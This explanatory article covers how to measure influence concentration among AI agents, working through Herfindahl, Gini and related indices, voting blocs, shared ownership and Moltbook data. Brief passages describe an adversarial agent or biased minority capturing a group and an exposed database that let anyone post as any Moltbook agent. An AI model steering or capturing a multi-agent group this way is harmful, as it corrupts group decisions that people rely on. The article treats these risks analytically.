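# Measuring how concentrated influence is in a population of AI agents

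## What influence concentration is and how it is measured

Influence concentration is the extent to which a few agents in a group determine the group's result, such as a passed proposal, an agreed answer or a popular post. AI agents increasingly work in groups, where they vote on which answer to return, debate a question over several rounds, hand tasks to one another or post on shared forums. Most of the tools for measuring influence concentration are older than language models and come from the study of voting bodies, markets and social networks.

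Agents that are equally likely to speak can still have unequal influence. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Who Is the Influencer?* with a game that has no right answer. Twenty-four agents choose among three meaningless five-letter labels. Each turn pairs two agents at random. One says a label, and the other adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it has heard. Every agent is equally likely to speak. Eight agents run on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one from the same family, and each agent's memory initially contains only its own model's label. In all seven model families, the label that took over was most often the strongest model's. In a simpler version with two labels and twelve agents per model, Claude Opus 5's label beat the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's in 39 of 48 runs.

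The advantage seems to come from a modest difference in behavior that counting seats or speaking turns would not reveal. Larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently. The researchers' fitted estimates for the Gemma 4 family show that when 60% of an agent's memory is one of two labels, the agent says that label 77% of the time if it runs on the largest model and 72% if it runs on the smallest. This difference adds up over hundreds of exchanges. The researchers estimated these figures from the same runs the figures are supposed to explain, so the account is consistent with the results but has not yet predicted any. A control experiment does support the account. With three models of nearly equal size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, not far from an even split.

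### Agents, populations and influence

"AI agent" has no settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. They group the qualities people look for into five categories: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals and coherence over time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only systems that can do most tasks independently, even if they still need a person for critical decisions.

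The label-naming agents would hardly pass that test, since they only output a five-letter string. A broader definition is enough for measuring influence. An agent is a running AI system with its own inputs and outputs, where the outputs can reach other agents or count towards a group decision. Two copies of one model are two agents if each has its own memory and vote.

A population of agents is a set of agents whose outputs can affect a common outcome. The analyst has to choose which agents to include, and the choice can change the measured concentration. On a forum, for example, the population could be every registered account or only the accounts that posted. Including a thousand silent accounts makes the active few look more dominant on some measures and does not change others. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "society" for many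 autonomous members that pursue their own objectives under shared rules and keep interacting over time. A panel of five AI judges is a population but not a society in this sense.

Influence is an agent's effect on a stated group outcome. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for studying networks of companies and states, distinguishes the ability to shape outcomes through one's position from the ability to affect other members' decisions. Both count as influence among AI agents, because an agent can change a result with its own vote or by changing how the others vote.

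Influence has to be measured over a stated outcome, because an agent's influence can differ from one outcome to another. An agent that drafts every proposal but has one vote in twenty has a great deal of influence over what comes to a vote and rather little over what passes, so no single figure would be right for both. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates exposure (whose messages an agent could have read) from realised influence (whose messages shaped its belief), on the grounds that a language model with limited attention takes in only part of what it is given.

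### Scoring the agents, then summarising the scores

Measuring influence concentration takes two steps. First, the analyst gives each agent an influence score, which measures how much that agent affects the stated outcome, and divides it by the total of all scores to get the agent's influence share. Second, the analyst combines these shares into a concentration index, a single number for the whole population. Common choices are the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one agent among many has all the influence.

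In the Opus and Haiku runs, for example, scoring each model by the number of runs its label won gives Opus 39 and Haiku 9, or shares of 0.81 and 0.19. Each model had twelve agents, so if a model's agents all mattered equally, each Opus agent had a share of about 0.068 and each Haiku agent about 0.016. Influence looks lopsided between the two models but much less so across the 24 agents, so a concentration figure means little without knowing what was scored.

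Most of the difficulty in measuring influence concentration lies in scoring each member's influence. Abeltino and colleagues list six families of methods, including centrality (how well connected a member is), pivotal voting power (how often a member's vote is decisive) and concentration measures. Centrality and voting power score individual members, while a concentration measure summarises existing scores. It can be calculated even if those scores track something other than influence.

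The scores themselves come from four sources:

- Activity and attention counts record how much each agent posts, comments or recommends, and how many replies or upvotes it gets.
- The formal decision rule, meaning the voting weights and the total needed to pass a proposal, lets an analyst work out how often each agent's vote would change the result before anyone has voted.
- The way agents revise their opinions shows whose starting view survives into the final one; Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted a model of opinion change to groups of five agents that discussed questions over five rounds, and found that a small subset dominated the consensus.
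- Interventions change or remove one agent and rerun the system to see what difference that makes.

These sources can give conflicting results. Moltbook is a social network whose members are supposed to be AI agents. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for the distribution of posts and comments across its agents, against 0.47 for comparable communities on Reddit, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports 0.992 for upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found commenting highly skewed, but found no lasting authority. Activity and upvotes on Moltbook are therefore at best indirect evidence that an agent influenced others.

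### Influence, outcomes and ownership

People use "concentration" for at least three properties of an agent population. Concentration of influence is the degree to which a few agents determine the result. Concentration of outcomes is the degree to which most agents choose the same option. Concentration of ownership is the degree to which a few people or companies run most of the agents. A measurement of one is weak evidence about the others.

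Outcomes are the easiest to mistake for influence because the same indices are used for both. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 720 agents a list of 48 unfamiliar songs. The agents in each group ran on the same model but had different personas. They took turns, and each agent acted once, picking four titles, reading the lyrics and recommending as many of the four as it liked. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, the Gini coefficient of the songs' shares was higher for 12 of the 13 models tested than when they could not. When the list was also in order of popularity, it was higher for all 13.

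That coefficient describes songs. Every agent had the same allowance, and none could recommend a song twice. Some influence was still unequal, because the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later agents' recommendations better than the songs' independent appeal did, in 12 models with the counts alone and in all 13 with the sorted list. The early agents had this influence because of their place in the queue. The songs' Gini coefficient does not capture it, and the researchers could detect it only by looking at agents by position.

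Outcomes can also be completely concentrated when no agent is dominant. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes populations of agents, all running the same model, that choose between two words. Above a certain size, every population that reaches consensus settles on the same word. If one agent were removed from a large population, the rest would presumably still settle on that word. Conversely, if one agent dictates every decision but picks a different option each time, outcomes are evenly spread even though that agent has all the influence.

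Influence scores for individual agents cannot show whether the agents share an owner. A thousand accounts with equal influence shares could all belong to one person. The security company Wiz, which found Moltbook's database open to anyone, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A controller is the person, organisation or model whose choices determine what one or more agents do. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that trading programs that rigidly execute a firm's strategy form a society of firms, not of agents.

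### A committee of five

A small committee makes the problem concrete, and it is worth keeping in mind because the main methods can all be tried on it. Five agents, A to E, vote yes or no on proposals. Their votes carry different weights:

| Agent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting weight | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 9. A proposal passes if the agents in favour have a combined weight of at least 5, the quota.

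A has four ninths (44%) of the weight, but the share of the group's decisions it settles may well be different. A cannot pass a proposal alone, but it needs the support of only one other agent, even E. The other four can pass a proposal over A's objection only if they all agree. B has twice the weight of C, but it is not clear from the table whether this ever lets B do anything that C can't. The weights also don't show what happens before the vote, when A might persuade the others every time or they might ignore it. D and E might be two copies of one model under one owner. Each of these possibilities changes how much A settles, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

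### Why people measure it

One reason is safety. If A settles most of what the committee does, a fault in A becomes a fault in the committee, and an attacker can largely control the committee by taking over A alone. Minegishi and colleagues survey earlier experiments that found that a single persuasive adversary, a small biased minority or a planning agent that mediates between the others can capture or steer a whole group. An attacker can also take over an agent without persuasion. The database that Wiz found held the login keys of every agent on Moltbook, including those with the highest reputation scores, so anyone who read it could have posted as any of them.

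The other reason is that a large group may effectively be pooling only a few judgements. Liu and colleagues give the standard calculation for a group that pools estimates. If the starting estimates are independent and equally noisy, the group does as well as a plain average of N agents, where N is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights on those estimates. Suppose one agent out of a hundred carries half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally. The group then does only as well as a plain average of about four agents. Adding another thousand agents barely helps, because N stays below four as long as one agent keeps half the weight.

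Concentration is not bad in itself. Bause and colleagues show that a debating group can beat a fixed average of its members if influence goes to whichever agent is competent on the question. In their experiments, influence went largely to the agent that was more confident than its peers. This is fine as long as confidence goes with competence, but it does harm when the most confident agent is wrong.

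Agents with equal votes can still supply few independent judgements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families one vote each on how pairs of sentences relate. Because the models tended to fail on the same items, the panel carried about as much information as two independent voters. On one dataset it was right 72% of the time, where independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that a bank of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and a trio of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to about 1.4. A low figure does not necessarily mean that a panel is inaccurate. When the study compared several banks on two datasets, the trio had the most accurate majority vote on one because its members were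 so accurate individually, though two banks whose judges were less accurate on average did better on the other. An index computed from voting weights would have shown no concentration in either Kohli's panel or the trio, because it would have counted nine equal judges in the first and three in the second.

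## Reducing influence shares to one number

Once every agent has an influence share, the second step is arithmetic, but the choice of formula can reverse the conclusion. If agents D and E on the five-agent committee merge into one, the Herfindahl index goes up and the Gini coefficient goes down. Economists faced this problem decades ago when measuring how far a few firms dominated a market, and most of the tools below come from their work.

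In the formulas, n is the number of agents in the population, and s₁, s₂ and so on are their influence shares, from largest to smallest. The shares add up to 1. In the worked example, each committee member's influence score is its voting weight, which may or may not be a good measure of influence.

### Four formulas

The Herfindahl index (HHI) has the formula:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared influence shares. It is 1 when one agent has all the influence and 1/n when n agents have equal shares. The committee's shares are 4/9, 2/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9, so its HHI is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/81 = 23/81, or 0.284. Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, traces the index to O. C. Herfindahl's study of the American steel industry.

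The HHI can be read as a probability. If a single agent settles each decision, and each agent's chance of doing so equals its share, the HHI is the chance that the same agent settles two decisions picked at random. Squaring also makes larger shares count disproportionately. A has 44% of the weight but contributes 16 of the 23 parts of the index, or 70%, while C, D and E together have a third of the weight and contribute 13%.

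The effective number is the reciprocal:

Effective number = 1/HHI

The committee's value is 81/23, or about 3.5. On this measure, influence is as concentrated among its five agents as it would be among about 3.5 agents with equal weights.

The Gini coefficient starts from the gaps between agents. The analyst takes every pair, adds up the differences between their scores, and divides by n times the total score:

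Gini = (sum of the gaps between all pairs) / (n × total score)

On the committee, A is 2 ahead of B and 3 ahead of each of C, D and E. B is 1 ahead of each of those three. The gaps sum to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14, so the Gini coefficient is 14/(5 × 9), or 0.311.

The top-k share is the simplest of the four:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The committee's top-1 share is 0.44 and its top-2 share is 0.67. Abeltino and colleagues note that the choice of k is arbitrary and can change the interpretation. An analyst can also set a threshold and find the smallest number of agents whose combined shares reach it. For a threshold of half the weight, the committee's number is two.

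### Few agents or unequal agents

The HHI measures concentration, while the Gini coefficient measures inequality. Rosenbluth calls a market concentrated when a small number of firms account for most of its output, and unequal when a small percentage of the firms do. A population of two equally influential agents and a population of a thousand equally influential agents both have a Gini coefficient of 0, but the HHI is 0.5 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

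The HHI reflects the number of agents as well as the inequality among them, and Rosenbluth gives a formula that separates the two:

HHI = (1 + c²)/n

Here c is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. The committee's mean weight is 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.17, so c² is 0.42 and the HHI is 1.42/5, which is 0.284 again. If the five agents had equal weights, c would be 0 and the HHI would be 0.2, so the other 0.084 comes from the inequality in their weights.

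The difference matters most in populations with many idle members. Five agents with equal influence have a Gini coefficient of 0 and an HHI of 0.2. If 95 agents with no influence are added, the same five agents still settle everything and the HHI stays at 0.2, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.95. In general, adding m idle agents to a group of n multiplies 1 − Gini by n/(n + m), so enough idle agents can push any group's Gini coefficient arbitrarily close to 1.

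Whether the HHI's insensitivity to very small members is a fault depends on the question being asked. In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, Ray and Singer describe a similar case in which ten nearly powerless members join five equal ones and take 0.1% each. The HHI barely moves, from 0.200 to 0.196. They object that the newcomers have made the system much more unequal, at least from one point of view, and that an index of power among states should perhaps reflect this. Their objection is much stronger when the newcomers are states with populations and interests of their own than when they are dormant accounts.

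Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants to run and evaluate AI models, shows how much the Gini coefficient and the HHI can differ on real data. Participants lock up tokens as a stake, and the evaluators' stakes determine how much their scores count. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how unevenly wallets held stake in each of the network's 64 markets, using data up to February 2025. The median Gini coefficient was 0.988, close to the value for one wallet holding all the stake. The median HHI was 0.089, equivalent to about eleven wallets with equal stakes, which is still few for a network with over 120,000 wallets.

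Lui and Sun also report that the top 1% of wallets held a median of 90% of the stake. A top share defined by a percentage has the same weakness as the Gini coefficient, in that adding idle members can raise it. This happens because the top group grows with the population. With five equal agents and 95 idle ones, the top 1% is one agent with 20% of the influence. If 400 more idle agents join, the top 1% is five agents with all of the influence. The share held by the top k agents, with k fixed, does not change when idle agents are added.

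### What economists ask of a concentration index

In 1977 the economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed a list of criteria for a concentration index. Latreille and Mackley, in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*, give all seven and say that economists generally treat the first four as the most important. Translated from firms to agents, three of those four are:

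- Moving influence from a smaller holder to a larger one should raise the index.
- A merger of two agents should raise it.
- A new agent with a below-average share should lower it, provided that the existing agents shrink in proportion.

The index should stay the same when an agent joins with no share, which is the limiting case of the last criterion.

The HHI meets all of these. Moving an amount d from an agent with share b to one with a larger share a adds 2d(a − b + d) to the HHI, which is always positive. Merging agents with shares a and b adds 2ab. Adding an idle agent leaves the HHI unchanged. The effective number also meets them, but in reverse, because it falls whenever the HHI rises.

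Three changes to the committee show how the other indices compare:

| Committee | Weights | HHI | Effective number | Gini | Top-2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.284 | 3.5 | 0.311 | 0.667 |
| B gives one unit to A | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.358 | 2.8 | 0.356 | 0.667 |
| D and E merge | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.309 | 3.2 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| Five idle agents join | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and five zeros | 0.284 | 3.5 | 0.656 | 0.667 |

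The Gini coefficient passes the transfer test and fails the other two. *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm* (Du Pisanie, 2013) shows the same pattern in a market of five firms with shares of 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent. When the two smallest firms merged, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.320 to 0.175, while the HHI rose from 0.265 to 0.275. A merger of the two largest firms raised both measures.

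The fall comes entirely from the change in n. Suppose that E does not merge with D but hands over its vote and stays on the roll with a weight of zero. The weights are then 4, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the Gini coefficient is 0.40, up from 0.311. The same agent casts the same combined vote in both cases, yet deleting E's account lowers the coefficient and keeping it raises it. An analyst who uses the Gini coefficient to monitor delegation among agents would have to decide first whether agents that have delegated still count. (Splitting one agent into several accounts causes trouble for every index here, including the HHI.)

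A new entrant can also move the two indices in opposite directions. In an exercise that Latreille and Mackley set for students, four firms have sales of 4,000, 3,000, 2,500 and 500, and a newcomer takes 5% of each firm's sales. The HHI falls from 0.315 to 0.287, as the criterion requires, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.275 to 0.360.

The top-2 share was the same in every row of the table. It changes only when influence moves between the top two agents and the rest, so it missed B's transfer to A. Hannah and Kay largely accepted this because a top-k share never moves in the wrong direction, but du Pisanie rejects it for not moving at all. Hannah and Kay's view seems reasonable when the measure is used for a single description of a group, but du Pisanie has the better argument when it is used to warn that one agent is starting to gain more influence than the others, unless k is 1.

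In practice, the choice among indices that measure concentration in Rosenbluth's sense has often mattered little. Hall and Tideman, in another paper called *Measures of Concentration* (1967), found the top-k share deficient in theory but not too different from the HHI on actual industry data. Rosenbluth ranked 26 American industries by their largest firm's share and again by the combined share of their four largest, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

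Swapping one of these indices for the Gini coefficient is riskier. Du Pisanie recounts a dispute over concentration in South African manufacturing. Fourie and Smit used the Gini coefficient and found that concentration had tended to rise between 1972 and 1982. Leach reworked the figures up to 1985 with Rosenbluth's index and found a downward trend. Fourie replied that Rosenbluth's index gives too much weight to small firms at the edge of an industry, whose numbers can grow without weakening the two or three firms that dominate it.

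Rosenbluth's index has one practical advantage, which is that anyone can calculate it from a published Gini coefficient and a headcount:

Rosenbluth's index = 1/(n × (1 − Gini))

For five equal agents, this is 1/(5 × 1), or 0.2. With the 95 idle agents included, it is 1/(100 × 0.05), also 0.2. A reader with only a Gini coefficient and the number of agents can therefore remove the effect of the idle agents.

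### When the curves cross

Hannah and Kay's fourth main criterion uses the concentration curve, which plots the top-1 share, the top-2 share and so on up to n. If one group's curve lies above another's everywhere, an index should rank the first group as more concentrated. If the curves cross, the criterion gives no ranking, and reasonable indices can disagree.

Suppose one agent in group A has 50% of the influence and five others have 10% each, while the three agents in group B have 35%, 35% and 30%. Group A has the larger top-1 share, at 50% to 35%. Group B has the larger top-2 share, at 70% to 60%, and is also more concentrated by HHI, at 0.335 to 0.300.

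Hannah and Kay's own family of indices makes this judgement adjustable. It replaces the square in the HHI with a power α of the analyst's choosing, and converts the result to a number of equal agents:

n(α) = (s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α)^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 2, this is the ordinary effective number, which is 3.3 for the first group and 3.0 for the second. With α = 3, the figures are 2.8 and 3.0, so the order reverses. Larger values of α give the biggest agent more weight, and as α grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the top share. There is no correct α, but an analyst who worries mainly about a single dominant agent should use a high α or report the top-1 share next to the HHI.

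### Small groups

Both indices have limits that depend on the number of agents, n, which makes it hard to compare a panel of five with a forum of thousands. The Gini coefficient cannot exceed (n − 1)/n. It reaches this maximum when one agent has all the influence, so it is 0.5 for two agents and 0.8 for five. A single agent has a Gini coefficient of 0, because there are no other agents to compare it with, but an HHI of 1.

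A common correction multiplies the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1), which makes its maximum 1 for a group of any size. It raises the committee's coefficient from 0.311 to 0.389. The correction can change which of two groups looks more unequal. In one of Ray and Singer's examples, a system of five states has a slightly higher Gini coefficient than a system of three, but after the correction the five-state system has 0.74 and the three-state system has 0.85. Not all published formulas include the correction, so two researchers can report different Gini coefficients for identical data. The correction does not offset the effect of idle agents. In the example with 95 of them, it raises the coefficient from 0.95 to 0.96.

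Small groups also tend to have lower Gini coefficients than large ones when the same process generates the scores. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed this for three common distributions and argued that it holds much more generally. Adjusting for sample size reduces the bias, but the remaining bias can be positive or negative. If a panel of five agents has a lower Gini coefficient than a population of five hundred, part of the difference may come from size alone.

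The HHI's minimum depends on the number of agents, as the Gini coefficient's maximum does. With five agents, the HHI cannot fall below 0.2, even if all have equal influence. The cut-offs that competition authorities use are therefore a poor guide to small groups. The American thresholds that Latreille and Mackley cite put high concentration above 0.18 on the scale used here, so a panel of five equal agents would count as highly concentrated. Lui and Sun quote a later version in which high concentration starts at 0.25, which would make the same panel only moderately concentrated.

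Ray and Singer remove the floor by subtracting 1/n from the HHI, dividing by 1 − 1/n and taking the square root. The result runs from 0 to 1 for any group of two or more, and the committee scores 0.32. But the rescaled score depends on the number of idle agents again. The five equal agents score 0 on their own and 0.44 once the 95 idle ones join. Any index that is 0 for every equal group and unaffected by idle agents must also be 0 for five equal agents with 95 idle ones.

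### Negative scores

All of these formulas assume that no agent has a negative score, but some ways of scoring influence can produce one. Suppose an analyst removes each of three agents in turn and records how the group's accuracy changes. Accuracy drops by 6 points without the first agent, drops by 5 without the second and rises by 8 without the third. The scores are 6, 5 and −8, which total 3, so the influence shares are 2.00, 1.67 and −2.67. The shares still add up to 1, but the HHI is 13.9, the effective number of agents is 0.07 and the Gini coefficient is 3.1. If the third score were −11, the total would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

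A result can fall between 0 and 1 even when the calculation has failed. For example, scores of 6, 5 and −1 give an HHI of 0.62 and a Gini coefficient of 0.47, which both look normal. *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) explains that once some values are negative, the coefficient no longer expresses inequality as a fraction of the maximum possible. There is no maximum if values can be negative without limit.

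The usual repairs are to set negative scores to zero or to drop the agents that have them. On the scores of 6, 5 and −8, the first repair gives a Gini coefficient of 0.36 and the second gives 0.05, while the HHI is 0.50 either way. De Battisti and colleagues criticise both repairs for discarding information, which here is the score of the agent with the largest effect. They also review corrections that force the coefficient back into the range from 0 to 1, and find problems with those as well.

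Another option is to ignore the signs. The scores become 6, 5 and 8, the HHI is 0.35 and the effective number is 2.9. This is a sensible measure of how many agents move the group's accuracy in either direction, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which agents the group relies on to be right. When both questions matter, it is safer to calculate separate indices for the agents that help and those that do harm, and to report the total score for each set alongside its index.

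### Which index answers which question

The effective number measures how many agents a group amounts to. When the shares are weights on pooled estimates, it is also the N in Liu and colleagues' calculation. The HHI contains the same information and is easier to use in algebra, but "three and a half agents" is easier to interpret than an HHI of 0.284.

The top-k share measures vulnerability to attack more directly, because k can be the number of agents that an attacker could plausibly take over. If the attacker needs a fixed amount of influence, such as half the voting weight, the smallest number of agents that together hold that amount is even more useful. This number should be a count rather than a percentage, because "under 1% of wallets" could mean one wallet or a hundred.

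The Gini coefficient is useful when membership is fixed and every member had a real chance to influence others. For example, an experimenter who gives twenty agents the same number of turns in a debate can reasonably use it to compare how unevenly influence was distributed in each run. On an open forum where anyone can register a thousand agents overnight, the coefficient may rise only because agents with no influence have joined.

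## Counting agents that share an owner or a model

A concentration index starts from a list of agents. An analyst can list each running instance (a single copy of a model with its own memory and inputs) separately, or group instances by underlying model, by operator (the person or organisation that runs them) or by developer (the company that trained the model).

Measured concentration can depend on whether an analyst counts instances, models, developers or operators. Each of the nine judges on Kohli's panel was a different model with one vote, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by instance or by model is 1/9, or 0.111. OpenAI and Meta each supplied two of the models, so the HHI by developer is 2 × (2/9)² + 5 × (1/9)², or 0.160, equivalent to 6.2 equal developers. One researcher ran the whole panel, so the HHI by operator is 1.

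The right unit to count depends on what the analyst is worried about. An attacker who steals one login gains control of one instance. A flaw from training affects every instance of a model, whoever runs it. An operator who wants to rig a vote can use all of their accounts, even if the accounts run on different models.

### Splitting one agent into several accounts

Suppose one agent has an influence share of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each. The HHI is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01, or 0.40, and the Gini coefficient is also 0.40. The large agent's owner then replaces it with six accounts that split its influence evenly. There are now ten accounts with 0.1 each, so the HHI falls to 0.10 and the Gini coefficient to 0, even though the owner still controls 60% of the influence.

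Splitting a share s evenly over m accounts cuts its contribution to the HHI from s² to s²/m. As m grows, the HHI in this example approaches 0.04, the other four agents' contribution, and the effective number approaches 25, although there are only five controllers. The Gini coefficient changes less predictably. It rises to 0.15 if the owner registers twelve accounts instead of six, because each of the owner's accounts is then smaller than everyone else's.

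This weakness follows from Hannah and Kay's merger criterion, because an index that rises when two agents merge must fall when one agent splits in two. The remedy is to add up the shares of all accounts with the same controller before calculating the index, which brings the HHI back to 0.40. This requires separate evidence about who controls each account, because the shares don't show it.

The example also assumes that the owner's total stays at 0.6, but where every account gets its own vote, an owner can raise that total by registering more accounts. Five separately owned agents with one vote each have an HHI of 0.20. If one owner registers five more accounts, the HHI by account falls to 0.10, while the HHI by controller rises to 0.40.

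### Agents that vote alike

Adding up shares works for influence that accumulates, such as posts or weights in an average. In a vote, a bloc's power also depends on the quota. On the committee where A, B, C, D and E have weights 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and the quota is 5, if C, D and E are copies of one model and always vote alike, they act as a single voter with weight 3. A and B have 6 votes between them, A and the bloc have 7, and B and the bloc have 5. Any two of the three voters can pass a proposal and none can do it alone, so all three have equal power.

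If A and B always vote alike instead, their combined weight of 6 decides everything, and C, D and E have no say.

The table below gives each agent's chance of being on the winning side if every separate voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. An agent with no influence would be on the winning side half the time.

| Agents that vote alike | A | B | C, D and E | HHI of voting weight by bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
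| None | 94% | 56% | 56% each | 0.284 |
| C, D and E | 75% | 75% | 75% each | 0.358 |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 50% each | 0.481 |

A loses only when the other four all vote the other way, which is rare when they vote separately but common when three of them are copies. Shared control can therefore lower or raise the concentration of power. The HHI of the weights rises in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the committee has become more balanced or is now run by A and B.

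### Who controls the agents on Moltbook

On a real platform, the analyst has to find out who controls the accounts. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners for Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, but these totals alone are not enough to tell whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had hundreds of thousands. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple loop.

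*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in a different population, where 99.99% of 106,916 linked accounts on X (formerly Twitter) controlled just one agent. The data cover about 120,000 agents that posted between late January and early March, a small fraction of those registered. Both findings could be right if most of the mass-registered agents never posted.

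One person may have several X accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identified 18,651 owner accounts, 31% of which had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them just to register agents.

Li also found that four accounts wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments collected in the site's first days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which points to a single operator running a script. Li's comparison of the texts is less conclusive because the comments were more varied than an ordinary account's. There may have been several operators, or one operator with many prompt templates. The four accounts contribute 0.030 to the HHI of comments if they count as four agents and 0.105 if they count as one.

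The 32% is a poor description of Moltbook as a whole. Nearly all of the four accounts' comments with readable timestamps were posted on 5 February, and their share then fell to 0.5%. The sample may also be far from complete. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day around that time, more than five times the number in Li's sample for the whole early period.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses other signs of shared control: identical posts, numbered names, and pairs of agents that are active in the same ten-minute windows. It reports 301 clusters of similar names and 160 pairs of agents with closely matching activity. In the largest case, the same command to create a crypto token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names.

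All of these signs can mislead. A token command only works in a fixed format, so unrelated owners could have posted the same text. Li placed 31% of early agents in groups with the same base name, but one of the largest groups was 125 agents called some version of "Gpt", a name many unrelated owners might choose. Researchers who report Gini coefficients for posts and upvotes on Moltbook avoid relying on these signs by assuming that every account is a separate agent.

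Moltbook's operators also partly control every agent that follows the site's instructions. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents that install these instructions fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry out the steps in it. When the operators redesigned the file in March, the number of daily posts halved. Suggestions, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until the operators made them explicit steps. Model developers may have similar control over agents, but this is harder to check because only 1.5% of the agents name the model they run on. Of those, 89% name Claude.

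### Using timing to separate people from agents

Li tried to identify which Moltbook agents people were prompting by hand. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent on a schedule. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person would post irregularly.

The test uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 12 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.2. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

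By this test, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 46,094 agents, 82% of those in the data, had posted too little to classify.

Li had no agents of known type to check the method against, and relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown in which every agent lost its login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-driven agents came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before their operators did. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak support for the method. Timing also had no significant association with the content of the posts or the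 type of owner account.

Irregular timing is poor evidence of a human. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists ordinary reasons for an agent to act off schedule: another user mentions it, the site limits its requests, or its owner's laptop shuts down. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 99 of the 100 busiest long-running agents as irregular, based on the timing of their posts and comments. Those agents were plainly automated, since the busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

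Regular timing is much better evidence, since hardly anyone would post on the exact half-hour, day and night, for a week, but it only indicates what triggered the post. *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs' study of malicious content on Moltbook, points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Someone who gives a hundred scheduled agents the same file controls all of them, yet Li's test would class all hundred as autonomous. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) takes the more cautious view, which seems right for counting controllers, that outsiders cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

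### Partly dependent agents

Agents with different owners and different models can still make the same mistakes, so counting them as either one agent or fully separate agents would be inaccurate. The correlation between their errors can represent the cases in between.

Suppose a group pools its agents' judgements in a weighted average, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Each judgement has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is:

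Variance = σ² × (sum of all wᵢ²) + ρσ² × (sum of wᵢwⱼ over all i ≠ j)

The first sum is the HHI of the weights. The two sums together equal (w₁ + w₂ + …)², which is 1, so the second is 1 − HHI. This gives:

Variance = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)HHI]

A plain average of N independent judgements has variance σ²/N. The group is therefore worth this many independent agents:

Effective team size = 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)HHI]

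If ρ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary effective number. If ρ is 1, the result is 1 however the weights are distributed. For N agents with equal weights, the formula becomes N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which comes from survey statistics, where it is applied to samples of people who resemble one another.

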